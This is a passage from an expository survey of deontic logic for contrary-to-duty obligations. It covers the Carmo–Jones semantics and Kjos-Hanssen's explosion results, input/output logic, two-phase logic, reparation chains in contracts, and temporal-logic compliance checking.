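Condition 5(d) justifies line 6 of the promise derivation, but Gabbay and Schlechta find it odd in other cases. Suppose that if you water the plants, you ought to water them and post a letter. By 5(d), you ought either to do both or not to water the plants. This resembles the older puzzle about posting a letter or burning it. One can reply that not watering the plants may well violate another duty. Condition 5(g) leads from lines 1 and 2 to line 7 without 5(d).

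Carmo and Jones have revised the list repeatedly. In 1997 they assumed 5(a) to 5(d), with the strong form of 5(c), and conjectured that they could add 5(e). Condition 5(e) extends the persistence that O(B/A) already requires to every obligation. Kjos-Hanssen's term paper refuted the conjecture with an argument that used 5(c), and in 2002 Carmo and Jones responded by weakening 5(c). An example from Kjos-Hanssen gives an independent reason for the weak form. James has proposed to both Alice and Beatrice, and both have accepted. He may then have a duty to marry each of them, but he cannot marry both.

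Gabbay and Schlechta showed that the 2002 axioms were incomplete, meaning that not everything true in all the models could be proved from them. In 2013 Carmo and Jones published completeness and decidability results for a system with 5(a), 5(b), 5(d), 5(e) and an infinite version of the weak 5(c).

### The 2017 conflict

In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations*, which appeared in 2017, Kjos-Hanssen showed that weakening 5(c) was not enough. Conditions 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) alone imply that if A is obligatory, any unrelated B is obligatory given that A is false. Let A be "you keep your promise" and B be "you burn down your friend's house":

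1. You ought to keep your promise (premise).
2. Given that you keep your promise or do not burn down the house, you ought to keep your promise (from 1, by 5(e)).
3. You ought to keep your promise or burn down the house (from 2, by 5(d)).
4. Given that you break your promise, you ought to keep it or burn down the house (from 3, by 5(e)).
5. Given that you break your promise, you ought to burn down the house (from 4, by 5(b)).

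Line 3 follows because 5(d) makes "if you keep your promise or do not burn down the house, you keep your promise" obligatory, and this is logically equivalent to "you keep your promise or burn down the house". In line 5, keeping the promise is no longer possible, so the only way to satisfy this disjunction is to burn down the house. The same argument shows that you ought not to burn it down, so deontic explosion occurs, but only in the context of the breach.

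A year later, two papers described implementations of the Carmo–Jones logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) gives the conditions on ob as axioms, with 5(c) in its weak form. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) describes the logic as robust in contrary-to-duty scenarios. The logic does avoid Chisholm's contradiction, but in the burning house, another contrary-to-duty scenario, a system with 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) gives absurd advice even though it is consistent.

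Kjos-Hanssen traces the conflict to two ways of understanding what is obligatory. Both start from the ideal worlds of a context:

- On one reading, everything true in all the ideal worlds is obligatory. This suits 5(d).
- On the other, a proposition is obligatory only if it picks out exactly the ideal worlds of the context. This suits 5(e).

The more generous reading causes trouble when combined with 5(e), even in the old example of the letter. On this reading, if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. By 5(e), this duty remains if you do not post the letter, so you ought to burn it. The stricter reading avoids this result because you never had a duty to post the letter or burn it, but it also loses ordinary inferences. If the ideal is to keep your promise and not apologise, you ought to do both, but on this reading it does not follow that you ought to keep your promise.

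He also shows how to get a betterness ranking of worlds from the ideal worlds of each context. Carmo and Jones had disagreed with Prakken and Sergot by denying that a logic needs such a ranking for contrary-to-duty obligations, and had conjectured that the key concept was what is settled. The two approaches may be closer than this suggests because, according to Gabbay and Schlechta, the condition for O(B/A) already forces ob to behave as if it came from a ranking.

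### The exam grades

Carmo and Jones revised the system again in *Carmo and Jones’ logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper derives a weaker kind of deontic explosion in this version using only 5(b), 5(e) and 5(f), so giving up 5(d) would block the argument about the burning house but not this derivation.

James takes an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst. The argument goes as follows:

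1. Given that his grade is A or B, it ought to be A (premise).
2. Given that his grade is C or D, it ought to be C (premise).
3. Given that it is A or B, it ought to be A or C (from 1, by 5(b), because C is impossible in this context).
4. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be A or C (from 2, by 5(b), because A is impossible in this context).
5. Given that it is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C (from 3 and 4, by 5(f)).
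6. Given that it is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C (from 5, by 5(e), because C is still possible).
7. Given that it is B, C or D, it ought to be C (from 6, by 5(b)).

So if James cannot get an A, he ought to get a C, although a B is available and better. By 5(e) again, if his grade is B or C, it ought to be C. The same steps, applied to "given A or C, it ought to be A" and "given B or D, it ought to be B", also imply that if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be B. James then has two incompatible duties, although nothing in the story suggests a dilemma.

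Kjos-Hanssen also gives a version of the example about marriage. James would most like to marry Alice. He quite likes her sister Beatrice, but he despises Deirdre and would rather stay single than marry her. If he cannot marry Alice, the logic implies that he ought to stay single.

The weak point is condition 5(e). In Hansson's semantics, 5(b) and 5(f) hold, and so does line 5, because the best grade is A and "A or C" is true if he gets an A. But once we rule out an A, the best remaining grade is B, so line 6 is false. Rational monotony, the law Åqvist's system G adds, lets an obligation persist when we add a permissible condition. Condition 5(e) lets an obligation persist whenever it can still be fulfilled, even if only in a way nobody had in mind. Prakken and Sergot ran into a similar difficulty when they let duties carry over into every context where people could still fulfil them.

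### One forbidden world

The 2026 paper also describes all finite models of the strongest version of the 1997 system, the one with 5(a), 5(b), 5(d), 5(e) and the strong form of 5(c). There are three kinds:

- Nothing is obligatory in any context.
- In each possible context, only what is true throughout that context is obligatory.
- There is exactly one forbidden world. In each context, a proposition is obligatory if it is true in every world of the context except possibly the forbidden one, and in at least one world of the context.

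The explosion argument shows why a real duty can exclude only one world. Suppose a duty excludes two. Given that someone violates it, any proposition that is still possible is obligatory, including "the first of these worlds is the actual one" and "the second is". By the strong form of 5(c), their conjunction is also obligatory, which contradicts 5(a) because the two cannot both be true. The duties in different contexts must also exclude the same world, because otherwise they would combine into a duty that excludes two.

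The system therefore cannot represent Chisholm's story. Jones's duty to help excludes two worlds, one where he stays at home and tells his neighbours he is coming and one where he stays at home without telling them. With only one forbidden world, the system cannot distinguish better from worse ways of breaking a duty, and that distinction was the reason for having a logic of contrary-to-duty obligations.

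Kjos-Hanssen checked all the mathematical claims in the paper with the proof assistant Lean, so there is little doubt that the conclusions follow from the conditions. One of these claims is that none of the five conditions follows from the other four. Whether a similar classification exists for the system with the weak form of 5(c) is an open question.

The paper also considers a duty to do A together with a duty to do B if one does not do A, assuming only 5(b) and the condition for O(B/A). In the model with the fewest obligations, one ought to bring about A as long as A is possible, and B after that. This model also satisfies 5(a), 5(c), 5(e) and 5(g), so these conditions are compatible with a simple contrary-to-duty obligation. The problem arises from combining 5(e) with 5(d) or 5(f).

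### Can either kind of obligation guide action?

Even if Carmo and Jones settle on a satisfactory list of conditions, the purpose of their operators is unclear. Daniel Rönnedal, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia's article, raises two objections.

One objection is that "ought" does not seem to be ambiguous. The duty to keep the promise and the duty to apologise look like the same kind of duty, in force at different times. A defender can reply that the logic does not need an ambiguous word, because both operators use the same function ob and differ only in the worlds they apply it to. Saint-Croix and Thomason similarly let "ought" depend on what the speaker takes for granted.

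The other objection is more serious. Rönnedal asks which obligations are supposed to guide action and goes through the possible answers:

- If both kinds do, you cannot follow them, because you cannot both apologise and keep your promise without apologising.
- If neither does, the logic does not tell anyone what to do.
- If only ideal obligations do, actual obligations seem to have no function.
- If only actual obligations do, you can get rid of your duty to help your friend by deciding not to help her.

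He considers the last answer the only reasonable interpretation but rejects it, because people can change their minds and a decision to do wrong should not cancel a duty. In the gentle murder case, this interpretation implies that once Smith has decided to murder Jones, his only actual obligation in the matter is to do it gently, although he could still put down the knife.

A defender might count a decision only if the agent can no longer reverse it. This answers the objection, but in cases like these it makes the actually open worlds the same as the potentially open ones, so we no longer need two operators. It also brings back the dog problem, since an owner who could still give his dog away would have no duty to put up a sign.

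It seems better to say that ideal obligations guide action and that actual obligations have a more limited use. Despite its name, an ideal obligation concerns the best that is still possible, including choices the agent has decided against, rather than perfect worlds. This fits the conclusion of *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one. For example, you ought to go to your friend's house as long as you can still get there.

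Actual obligations then serve as advice for someone who will not reconsider. If Jones can phone only at noon, would have to leave at two, and has decided to stay in bed, he ideally ought to phone and go. But given his decision, he ought not to phone, and his neighbours would surely agree. In logics where this obligation arises only once the breach is settled, the advice would come too late, because the breach is not settled until two. The Carmo–Jones logic does not give the ideal obligation priority over the actual one, so the defender has to add that priority.

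The defender also has to accept that violating an actual obligation is not always wrong. Suppose Jones decides at noon to stay in bed but phones his neighbours anyway, and at two he changes his mind and goes. He has done everything he ideally ought to do, yet he has violated an actual obligation, because the logic implies that at noon he actually ought not to phone. Gabbay and Schlechta suggest representing time and intentions explicitly, because leaving them implicit often leads to counterintuitive results. One could then say that the obligation not to phone depended on a plan that Jones later gave up.

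## Obligations computed from a list of norms

In Carmo and Jones's logic, the function ob specifies what is obligatory in each context, but not where these obligations come from. In practice, most obligations come from rules that somebody has laid down. Another family of theories therefore starts with a list of rules, each with a condition and a duty, and computes from it what someone ought to do in a given situation. Some programs that check legal compliance work in a similar way.

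### Norms without truth values

This approach also has a philosophical motivation. The command "John, leave the room" is neither true nor false, but "according to the house rules, John ought to leave the room" is one or the other, because it describes what the rules require. Broersen and colleagues call such a description a normative proposition, to distinguish it from the norm itself.

If norms have no truth values, it is unclear how there can be a logic of norms. Logicians usually define a valid argument as one that cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and this definition does not apply to commands. But the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen observed in 1937 that some arguments from commands to commands seem as compelling as any others.

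David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre proposed input/output logic in 2000 to avoid this problem. They wanted a logic of conditional norms that does not assume that directives have truth values, as they explain in *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003). They write a norm as a pair (A, B), where A is the condition and B is the duty. The pair is not a formula, so it does not need a truth value. Ordinary logic applies only to the facts and to the contents of the duties.

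### Computing Jones's duties

The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Take the facts of the situation and everything that follows from them.
2. Find every rule on the list whose condition is among these facts.
3. Collect the duties in these rules and everything that follows from them.

A version with chaining allows a duty to trigger further rules. We treat the duties found so far as facts when looking up rules, and repeat the search until it yields no new duties. This corresponds to deontic detachment. Other versions also allow reasoning by cases, so that a duty is derived if it would follow whichever way an open question is answered.

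In Chisholm's story, the list contains (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), which mean that Jones ought to go, that he ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, and that he ought not to tell them if he does not go. The input is the fact ¬g, that Jones does not go.

Without chaining, the first and third rules apply, and the output is that he ought to go and ought not to tell. These duties are consistent, but together they require him to go unannounced, as in the pragmatic oddity. With chaining, we add g to a set of facts that already contains ¬g. Everything follows from this contradiction, so all three rules apply. The output then contains both t and ¬t, and therefore everything else.

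When the output conflicts with the input, Makinson and van der Torre's *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) uses only part of the list. It selects the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts, meaning that adding any other rule from the list would bring back the conflict.

For Jones there is only one such set. Any set that contains (⊤, g) has g in its output, which contradicts ¬g. The other two rules cause no trouble, so we keep both. Only (¬g, ¬t) applies, and the output is that he ought not to tell them. The table compares this with the situation before anything is known about what he does:

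| Facts | Chaining | Duties without the constraint | Duties with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Go | Go |
| None | Yes | Go and tell | Go and tell |
| He does not go | No | Go and do not tell | Do not tell |
| He does not go | Yes | Everything | Do not tell |

Chaining therefore makes no difference to the constrained output after the breach, but before the breach it is the only way to derive the duty to phone the neighbours, because it is not yet established that Jones will go.

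The result depends on which facts we enter. If we enter ¬g at noon, when Jones is still in bed but could catch the two o'clock train, the method drops his duty to go. It gives sensible advice only if the input is settled, so it has the same difficulty with breaches that are certain but avoidable.

### Comparison with rankings of worlds

On a ranking where any two worlds are comparable and every condition has a best world, nobody can have conflicting duties. A list can contain any rules people have laid down, including ones that conflict. If you make incompatible promises to Jones and Smith, there are two sets of rules, one for each promise, that are as large as they can be without making their output inconsistent. Makinson and van der Torre call the collection of their outputs the outfamily. We can count something as a duty if it is in at least one of these outputs, or only if it is in all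 of them. On the first reading you have both duties, and on the second you have neither. If you also ought to pay your taxes, that duty is in both outputs, so you have it on either reading.

The method does not handle exceptions, however. In Horty's table manners example, if the dish is asparagus, the general rule and the asparagus rule each have a consistent output on their own but not together. We again get two sets, as if you faced a dilemma. To get the right answer, we have to write the exception into the general rule or rank the rules by priority.

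A list also contains more information about which duties survive a breach than a ranking does. If you ought to keep your promise and ought to pay your taxes, and you break the promise, we drop only the rule about the promise. Prakken and Sergot wanted this result for the man who misses a birthday party and still owes taxes. But it depends on how we write the rules. If a single rule requires both, we have to drop all of it, including the duty to pay, even though the two lists have the same output before the breach.

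**Detecting violations.** When Jones stays at home, Og remains true in the ranking semantics, but g is no longer in the output of constrained input/output logic. The rule (⊤, g) is still on the list, so we can find the violation by looking for rules whose condition is true and whose duty is unfulfilled. But this test also counts a diner who properly eats asparagus with her fingers as violating the general rule against eating with the fingers, unless that rule includes the exception.

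We could keep g in the output by requiring only that the duties be consistent with each other, not with the facts. Without chaining, all three rules then stay in use, and Jones ought to go without telling anyone. This brings back the pragmatic oddity, which requiring consistency with the facts avoids by dropping the violated duty.

Testing whether a formula is a law of one of Åqvist's systems can in principle involve exponentially large models. The basic input/output method needs far less computation. It checks whether the facts imply each rule's condition, then whether the collected duties imply the duty in question. For Jones's three rules without chaining, that makes four checks. Each check amounts to asking whether a propositional formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem (SAT), and fast programs exist for solving it. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates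 reasoning in these logics into SAT problems.

Applying the constraint takes more computation, because we may have to compare many sets of rules. If someone has made ten unrelated pairs of incompatible promises, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, largest sets. In the worst case, we would have to check all of them to find out whether a duty is in every output.

### Two-phase deontic logic

The unconstrained method lets a rule apply in every situation more specific than its condition, including those where someone has already broken it. One could restrict this strengthening of conditions instead of removing rules from the list. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* does so with a weakened form of rational monotony, the law that Åqvist's system G adds. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, found that one restriction is not enough, because the order of the steps in a derivation also matters.

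Their restriction allows us to add a condition only if it remains possible to fulfil the duty. We cannot go from "Smith ought not to murder Jones" to "given that he murders him, he ought not to murder him". But the contradiction returns by a detour:

1. O(¬m/⊤) (premise: Smith ought not to murder Jones)
2. O(¬n/⊤) (from 1, because anyone who does not murder does not murder gently)
3. O(¬n/m) (from 2, by adding the condition that he murders, which he can do violently)
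4. O(n/m) (premise: given that he murders, he ought to do it gently)
5. O(n ∧ ¬n/m) (from 3 and 4)

The mistake happens between lines 1 and 3. Line 3 is a duty for murderers, but we derived it from the duty not to murder, and Smith cannot fulfil both. Van der Torre and Tan hold that a contrary-to-duty obligation should never follow from its own primary obligation.

The same detour produces a conflict in Chisholm's story. From Og and O(t/g) we can derive O(g ∧ t/⊤), that Jones ought to go and tell. Weakening this gives O(t/⊤), and adding the condition that he stays at home gives O(t/¬g), which conflicts with O(¬t/¬g). We could not have added that condition to O(g ∧ t/⊤) directly, because Jones cannot both stay at home and go, but the weakening removed g from the duty.

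Van der Torre and Tan therefore divide every derivation into two phases. In the first, we may add conditions, join duties and apply deontic detachment. In the second, we may only weaken what we have derived. The logic uses two obligation operators, one for the premises and one for the conclusions, and we can pass from the first to the second but not back. In Jones's case, we can derive that he ought to tell his neighbours and that he ought not to tell them if he stays at home. We can no longer derive that he ought to tell them if he stays at home.

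This order of steps also prevents conflicts from spreading. Suppose that you ought to meet Jones and also ought not to meet him, and that we may join only duties you can fulfil together. From the first duty we can infer that you ought to meet him or burn down his house. Joining this with the second duty yields that you ought to burn down the house. Two-phase logic does not allow this, because we would be joining a duty that we have already weakened. It does allow the harmless inference about the shop with the frozen accounts, because there we join the duties before concluding that the shop ought to repair the machine.

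Reasoning by cases has a similar problem. Suppose we ought to be disarmed if there will be a nuclear war, and also if there will not. We can conclude that we ought to be disarmed in any case, and then add the condition that there will be a war if and only if we disarm. It follows that we ought to disarm even though this leads to war. If reasoning by cases belongs to the second phase, we can no longer add the condition after using it.

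Two-phase logic gives Jones no unconditional duty after the breach. Van der Torre and Tan reject factual detachment because it would bring the contradiction back, so the duty not to tell remains conditional. Their results also depend on which rules are stated explicitly. If the neighbours' association adds the rule "Jones ought to tell them", which already followed from its other rules, it becomes a premise of the first phase. We can then add the condition that he stays at home, which gives him conflicting duties. Prakken and Sergot's proposal about explicit rules had the same effect when someone added a ban on poodles to a ban on dogs.

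### Norms as constraints in a logic program

In answer set programming, a programmer writes facts, rules and constraints, and a solver searches for answer sets, the possible worlds that satisfy them. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, translate an obligation into a constraint that excludes every world in which the duty is unfulfilled. They think the solution to Chisholm's paradox should be simple, since people easily cope with sets of rules like his.

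A strict constraint that Jones goes to help would make violations impossible, so the encoding adds an exception for when other information establishes that he does not go. The other two constraints exclude worlds where he goes without telling and worlds where he stays at home but tells. Given that he does not go, the solver finds a single acceptable world, in which he neither goes nor tells. This agrees with constrained input/output logic and involves no contradiction. The same encoding works for the dog and the warning sign because it doesn't use time.

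But the encoding loses much of what the norms express. If we leave open whether Jones goes, the solver finds two acceptable worlds, one in which he goes and tells his neighbours he is coming and one in which he does neither. It doesn't rank the first above the second, so we can't conclude that Jones ought to help his neighbours. If he stays at home but tells them he is coming, the solver finds no acceptable world, because only the first duty has an escape clause. Similarly, the encoding of gentle murder rules out Smith murdering Jones violently, whereas a court would want to describe that as a second violation.

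Gupta and colleagues consider it natural to drop an obligation once someone has violated it, and they count not needing a constant for violations as an advantage. But they treat exceptions in the same way, for example by including an escape clause for asparagus in the rule against eating with one's fingers. Violations and exceptions therefore have the same form, and the program cannot distinguish someone who broke a rule from someone who was exempt from it.

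Their longer example, about a borrowed car, comes closer to recording failures. The borrower ought to return the car and, if he does, ought to do so by noon and with the battery as full as before. Each duty has its own escape clause, which lists excuses such as a wreck, an illness or a lack of money. If he is ill and returns the car at two, the output includes the failure to return it by noon, along with the reasons. But if he simply forgets the time, none of the listed excuses applies, so there is no acceptable world for him. The program can therefore represent excused failures but not unexcused ones, for which contrary-to-duty obligations matter most.

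### Norms as default rules

*A logic for default deontic reasoning*, by Mario Piazza and Andrea Sabatini, treats norms as rules of inference. It builds on default logic, where a rule lets us draw a conclusion from a condition as long as certain other statements do not follow. Each step of a derivation has a list of statements that must be provable and a list of statements that must not be. A derivation counts as a proof only if it meets the requirements in both lists.

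In the example of the manager and the budget, we can prove from an empty set of facts that she ought to review the budget. From the fact that she does not review it, we can prove that she ought not to submit it. We cannot combine the two proofs, because her duties have to be consistent with the facts, so the duty to review the budget holds only relative to the empty set. The rule that she ought to submit the budget if she reviews it has a factual condition, so before the breach we cannot infer that she ought to submit it. The logic also allows rules whose condition is itself an obligation, and chaining would require one.

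In another example, someone is fined if she double-parks and ought not to double-park. The violation is then an explicit part of the reason for the fine, as Prakken and Sergot asked. But the fine follows only because Piazza and Sabatini do not require the ban on double-parking to be consistent with the facts. If they did, the ban would conflict with the fact that she double-parks. They do require this consistency for the manager's duties. Without it, the manager ought both to review the budget and not to submit it, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

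Whoever writes the rules therefore has to decide for each norm whether a duty can still be used in further reasoning after it is violated. Piazza and Sabatini give no general criterion for this, and they leave priorities among norms for future work. Their notion of consequence is also permissive, since a duty follows if at least one consistent way of applying the rules supports it. In the two-promises case, we could prove that you ought to meet Jones and, separately, that you ought not to.

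## Chains of reparation in contracts and legal compliance

Contracts often specify what a party must do after breaking a term, and sometimes what follows if the party fails to do that too. A buyer who pays late but with interest has broken the contract, but has done what it requires of late payers. Governatori and Rotolo's *Logic of Violations* (2006) introduced the operator ⊗ to describe this situation. Their system starts from a list of norms, as input/output logic does, and adds rules for combining a duty with the duty that applies when someone breaks it.

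The formula A ⊗ B is read as "B is the reparation of A". In the longer chain A ⊗ B ⊗ C, A is obligatory. If A does not happen, B is obligatory, and doing B makes up for the violation of A. If B does not happen either, C is obligatory, and doing C makes up for the violation of B.

### Why ⊗ is neither "or" nor "if"

Suppose a supplier delivers goods and sends an invoice on 1 March. The contract has four clauses:

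1. The buyer must pay €10,000 within 30 days, which means by 31 March.
2. If she does not, she must pay €10,100 by 30 April, which includes €100 in interest.
3. If she does neither, the supplier may terminate the contract.
4. If she does neither, she must return the goods by 15 May.

Let p stand for paying €10,000 by 31 March, q for paying €10,100 by 30 April, and r for returning the goods by 15 May. Clauses 1 and 2 together amount to p ⊗ q.

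Under both p ⊗ q and p ∨ q, a buyer who does either p or q ends up in an acceptable position. But the order of the links in a chain matters, whereas p ∨ q means the same as q ∨ p. A buyer who pays €10,100 in April has violated a duty and made up for it under p ⊗ q, while under p ∨ q she has chosen one of two permitted ways to pay.

A material conditional does no better, since ¬p → q is equivalent to p ∨ q. The dyadic obligation O(q/¬p) is closer, but it leaves open whether paying with interest makes up for the breach. The duty to murder gently if one murders has the same form, and murdering gently does not make up for the murder.

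The ⊗ operator may add less to the logic than it seems to. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang 2020) shows how to translate a substantial fragment of the later logics with ⊗ into a modal logic whose only deontic operator is O.

### Merging clauses and dropping redundant ones

Drafters often put a duty and its reparation in different clauses. Governatori and Rotolo's main rule brings them together:

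- From "A is obligatory" and "if not A, then C is obligatory", infer A ⊗ C.

The rule also extends existing chains. We can infer A ⊗ B ⊗ C from A ⊗ B and "if neither A nor B, then C is obligatory". In the example, clauses 1 and 2 give p ⊗ q, and adding clause 4 gives p ⊗ q ⊗ r.

Clauses 1, 2 and 4 are now redundant, because the chain includes everything they require. Governatori and Rotolo say that one norm subsumes another if it includes the other's content, and they delete the subsumed norm. They finish merging before they delete anything, because a clause that one chain makes redundant may still be needed to build another.

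Clause 3 is not part of the chain, because every link in a chain is a duty and this clause gives the supplier a permission without requiring anything of the buyer.

One breach can lead to several reparations. If a fifth clause requires late payers to cover a €40 collection fee, merging it with clause 1 produces a second chain, and a late buyer has to satisfy both chains. Sometimes the violator may choose between reparations. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, John eats a cake that his mother was keeping for guests, and she tells him to buy another cake or apologise. They represent this with two chains that contain the same reparations in opposite orders, so that each reparation compensates for not making the other.

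If one clause requires an act after a breach and another forbids it after the same breach, the two cancel out, leaving only the primary duty, with no reparation. This is a strange outcome for a real contract, where a court would probably try to work out which clause the parties meant.

### Full compliance, compliance by reparation and breach

A chain allows three verdicts on what someone has done:

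- **Full compliance:** the condition of the norm does not apply, or the first duty in the chain is fulfilled.
- **Compliance by reparation:** the first duty is violated, but a later link makes up for this.
- **Breach:** every duty in the chain is violated.

Governatori and Rotolo call these situations ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal, and they acknowledge a debt to Jones and Pörn's work on ideality. The worst verdict on any single norm is the verdict on the whole contract. For the chain p ⊗ q ⊗ r, we get the following:

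| What the buyer does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pays €10,000 on 20 March | Full compliance |
| Pays €10,100 on 20 April | Compliance by reparation |
| Pays nothing and returns the goods on 10 May | Compliance by reparation |
| Pays €10,000 on 20 April, pays no interest and keeps the goods | Breach |
| Pays nothing and keeps the goods | Breach |

These verdicts depend on merging the clauses first. If clauses 1 and 2 remained separate norms, a buyer who paid with interest in April would comply with clause 2 but violate clause 1, which has no reparation on its own, so she would be in breach. Governatori and Rotolo consider this the wrong answer and therefore always judge behaviour by the merged norms.

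The scheme is coarse. A buyer who pays three weeks late with interest gets the same verdict as one who never pays and returns the goods, although the supplier would hardly see these as equal. Nor does the logic rank the first option above the second for a buyer who has just missed the March deadline. Governatori and Rotolo suggest fixing this by adding degrees of violation, which would count how far down the chain someone has gone.

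Programs that check business processes also use the idea of compliance by reparation. For example, *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) represents norms as if-then rules in defeasible deontic logic and checks a process for violated obligations. A process with a compensated violation still counts as compliant. Explicit permissions affect such a check only by removing contrary obligations, and the case study does not need them.

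### Deadlines, continuing duties and debts

The letter p hides a deadline, and the time at which someone violates a duty depends on what kind of duty it is. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish three kinds:

- A punctual obligation has to be fulfilled as soon as it arises, such as handing over a receipt on payment.
- An achievement obligation requires something at least once before a deadline, such as paying by 31 March.
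- A maintenance obligation requires something throughout a period, such as keeping the supplier's prices confidential for a year.

A buyer who has not paid by 20 March has not violated anything yet. If she reveals the prices that day, she violates the duty of confidentiality immediately, even if she says nothing more about them for the next eleven months.

We also need to know whether a duty still requires action after it is violated. A caterer who misses a wedding can no longer cater for it. But the buyer still owes €10,000 on 1 April, and after leaking one price she still has to keep the others to herself. Her debt explains why she owes interest, and it is still a reason to pay the €10,000.

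Chains handle such duties badly unless the drafter is careful. Suppose clause 2 only required late payers to pay €100 in interest by 30 April. The merged chain would then be "pay €10,000 by 31 March ⊗ pay €100 by 30 April", and a buyer who paid only the interest would comply by reparation. The actual clause 2 avoids this because the €10,100 it requires includes the original debt. The drafter could also add a separate duty to pay the €10,000 that continues until the buyer pays it.

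The opposite mistake is to require too much. If we could join a duty with its own reparation, a late buyer would owe both sums, €20,100 in total. Governatori and Rotolo ruled out this combination in their work on the pragmatic oddity.

### The dispute about temporal logic

Engineers often use linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify how a system should behave. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is one possible sequence of the system's states. Gφ means that φ is true now and always afterwards, and Fφ means that φ is true now or later. Good software can check whether all the runs of a system satisfy a formula, which is a reason to write laws as LTL formulas and check compliance in the same way.

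Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that this can give the wrong verdict when a law allows for reparation. He invented a Privacy Act, modelled on Australian privacy law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
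3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless one is permitted to collect personal information.

Personal and medical information do not overlap in this Act. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds, realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for its violation of section 1. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either. It has therefore violated section 3. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a pseudo-empirical validation, since only a court could settle the matter.

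Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori's translation has four formulas:

1. ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B): without a court order, the company never collects personal information, or it collects some and destroys it then or later.
2. C → FA: with a court order, it eventually collects personal information.
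3. G¬A → G¬D: if it never collects personal information, it never collects medical information.
4. FA → FD: if it eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information.

In these formulas ⊗ is a temporal operator that he defines. The formulas are all true of the company's run. Formula 1 is true because the company collects personal information and then destroys it. Formula 2 is trivially true because the company has no court order. Formula 3 is true because its condition is false, since the company does collect personal information. Formula 4 is true because the company collects medical information at the same time as personal information. The company therefore passes the check although it has broken the law.

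There is an argument for translating "permitted" as "eventually", though it looks odd. If "A is forbidden" becomes G¬A, and A is permitted when it is not forbidden, then "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA.

In their reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame this translation and not LTL. Being allowed to do something is completely different from doing it sooner or later. They show that LTL can sort runs correctly using one formula for each verdict:

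| Verdict | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) | At every moment there is a court order or no collection |
| Compliance by reparation | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) | There is some illegal collection of personal information, destruction follows every time, and there is no illegal collection of medical information |
| Breach | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) | At some moment there is illegal collection of medical information, or of personal information that is never destroyed |

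Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas, and the company's run satisfies the last.

Governatori's translation also fails in the other direction. Formula 2 is false for a company that obtains a court order and then collects nothing. Formula 4 is false for a company that illegally collects personal information, destroys it and never collects medical information, although under the Act it has made up for its violation. Both failures arise because the translation takes a prohibition to mean that something never happens, so the absence of a prohibition means that it will happen.

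Governatori anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that his argument concerned one particular formalisation, and that one could always list the compliant runs and construct formulas from them. He considered that approach useless, because people would already have done the legal reasoning and would learn nothing new from the check.

The formulas of Alechina and colleagues are short and apply to runs nobody has looked at, but people have to do some of the reasoning before writing them. Section 3 of the Act makes an exception for anyone permitted to collect personal information, and the formulas replace this with "has a court order". If the legislature later allowed collection with a person's consent, section 3 would extend that permission to medical information without any change in its wording, but someone would have to rewrite all three formulas. LTL can express the results of applying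 the Act, but this approach does not use it to derive who has permission.

Neither set of formulas records which information the company destroyed. If the company illegally collects files on Monday and more files on Tuesday, and destroys only Tuesday's, B is true on one day and seems to make up for both violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes earlier work that handles this problem with norm instances, which link the particulars of a norm to those of its violation and sanction. For the invoice, an instance would record that a payment of €10,100 belongs to the invoice of 1 March.

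More recent work by Soldà and colleagues adds separate operators for obligation and prohibition to a temporal logic, and defines permission as explicit evidence against a prohibition. Something can be both obligatory and forbidden only if one of the two norms has been violated, which lets the logic represent gentle murder. Checking whether a set of formulas in the full logic is satisfiable is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take an exponential amount of memory. For a smaller fragment that still covers planning with deontic goals, they give an efficient translation into LTL, so people can write norms using the deontic operators and the computer can process them in LTL.

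### Languages for contracts

Cristian Prisacariu and Gerardo Schneider designed a language for electronic contracts in 2007. Like Meyer's logic, it is about actions and draws on dynamic logic. They attach the reparation directly to the duty, so O_C(α) means that a party must perform the action α and that clause C applies if the party does not. C can be any clause, including a permission, whereas every link in a chain has to be a duty. The supplier's right to terminate can therefore be the last step, after the duty to pay and the duty to pay with interest.

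The language describes the order of actions but needs an addition to express dates. Timed dyadic deontic logic, which Karam Kharraz, Martin Leucker and Schneider proposed in 2021, combines conditional obligations with time limits. In the invoice example, the dates in p ⊗ q are part of what p and q stand for, so the formula doesn't show that 31 March comes before 30 April, or that on 10 April a late buyer still has twenty days. A conditional obligation with explicit dates does show this, but it still needs something like ⊗ or Prisacariu and Schneider's subscript to show that paying with interest makes up for the delay.

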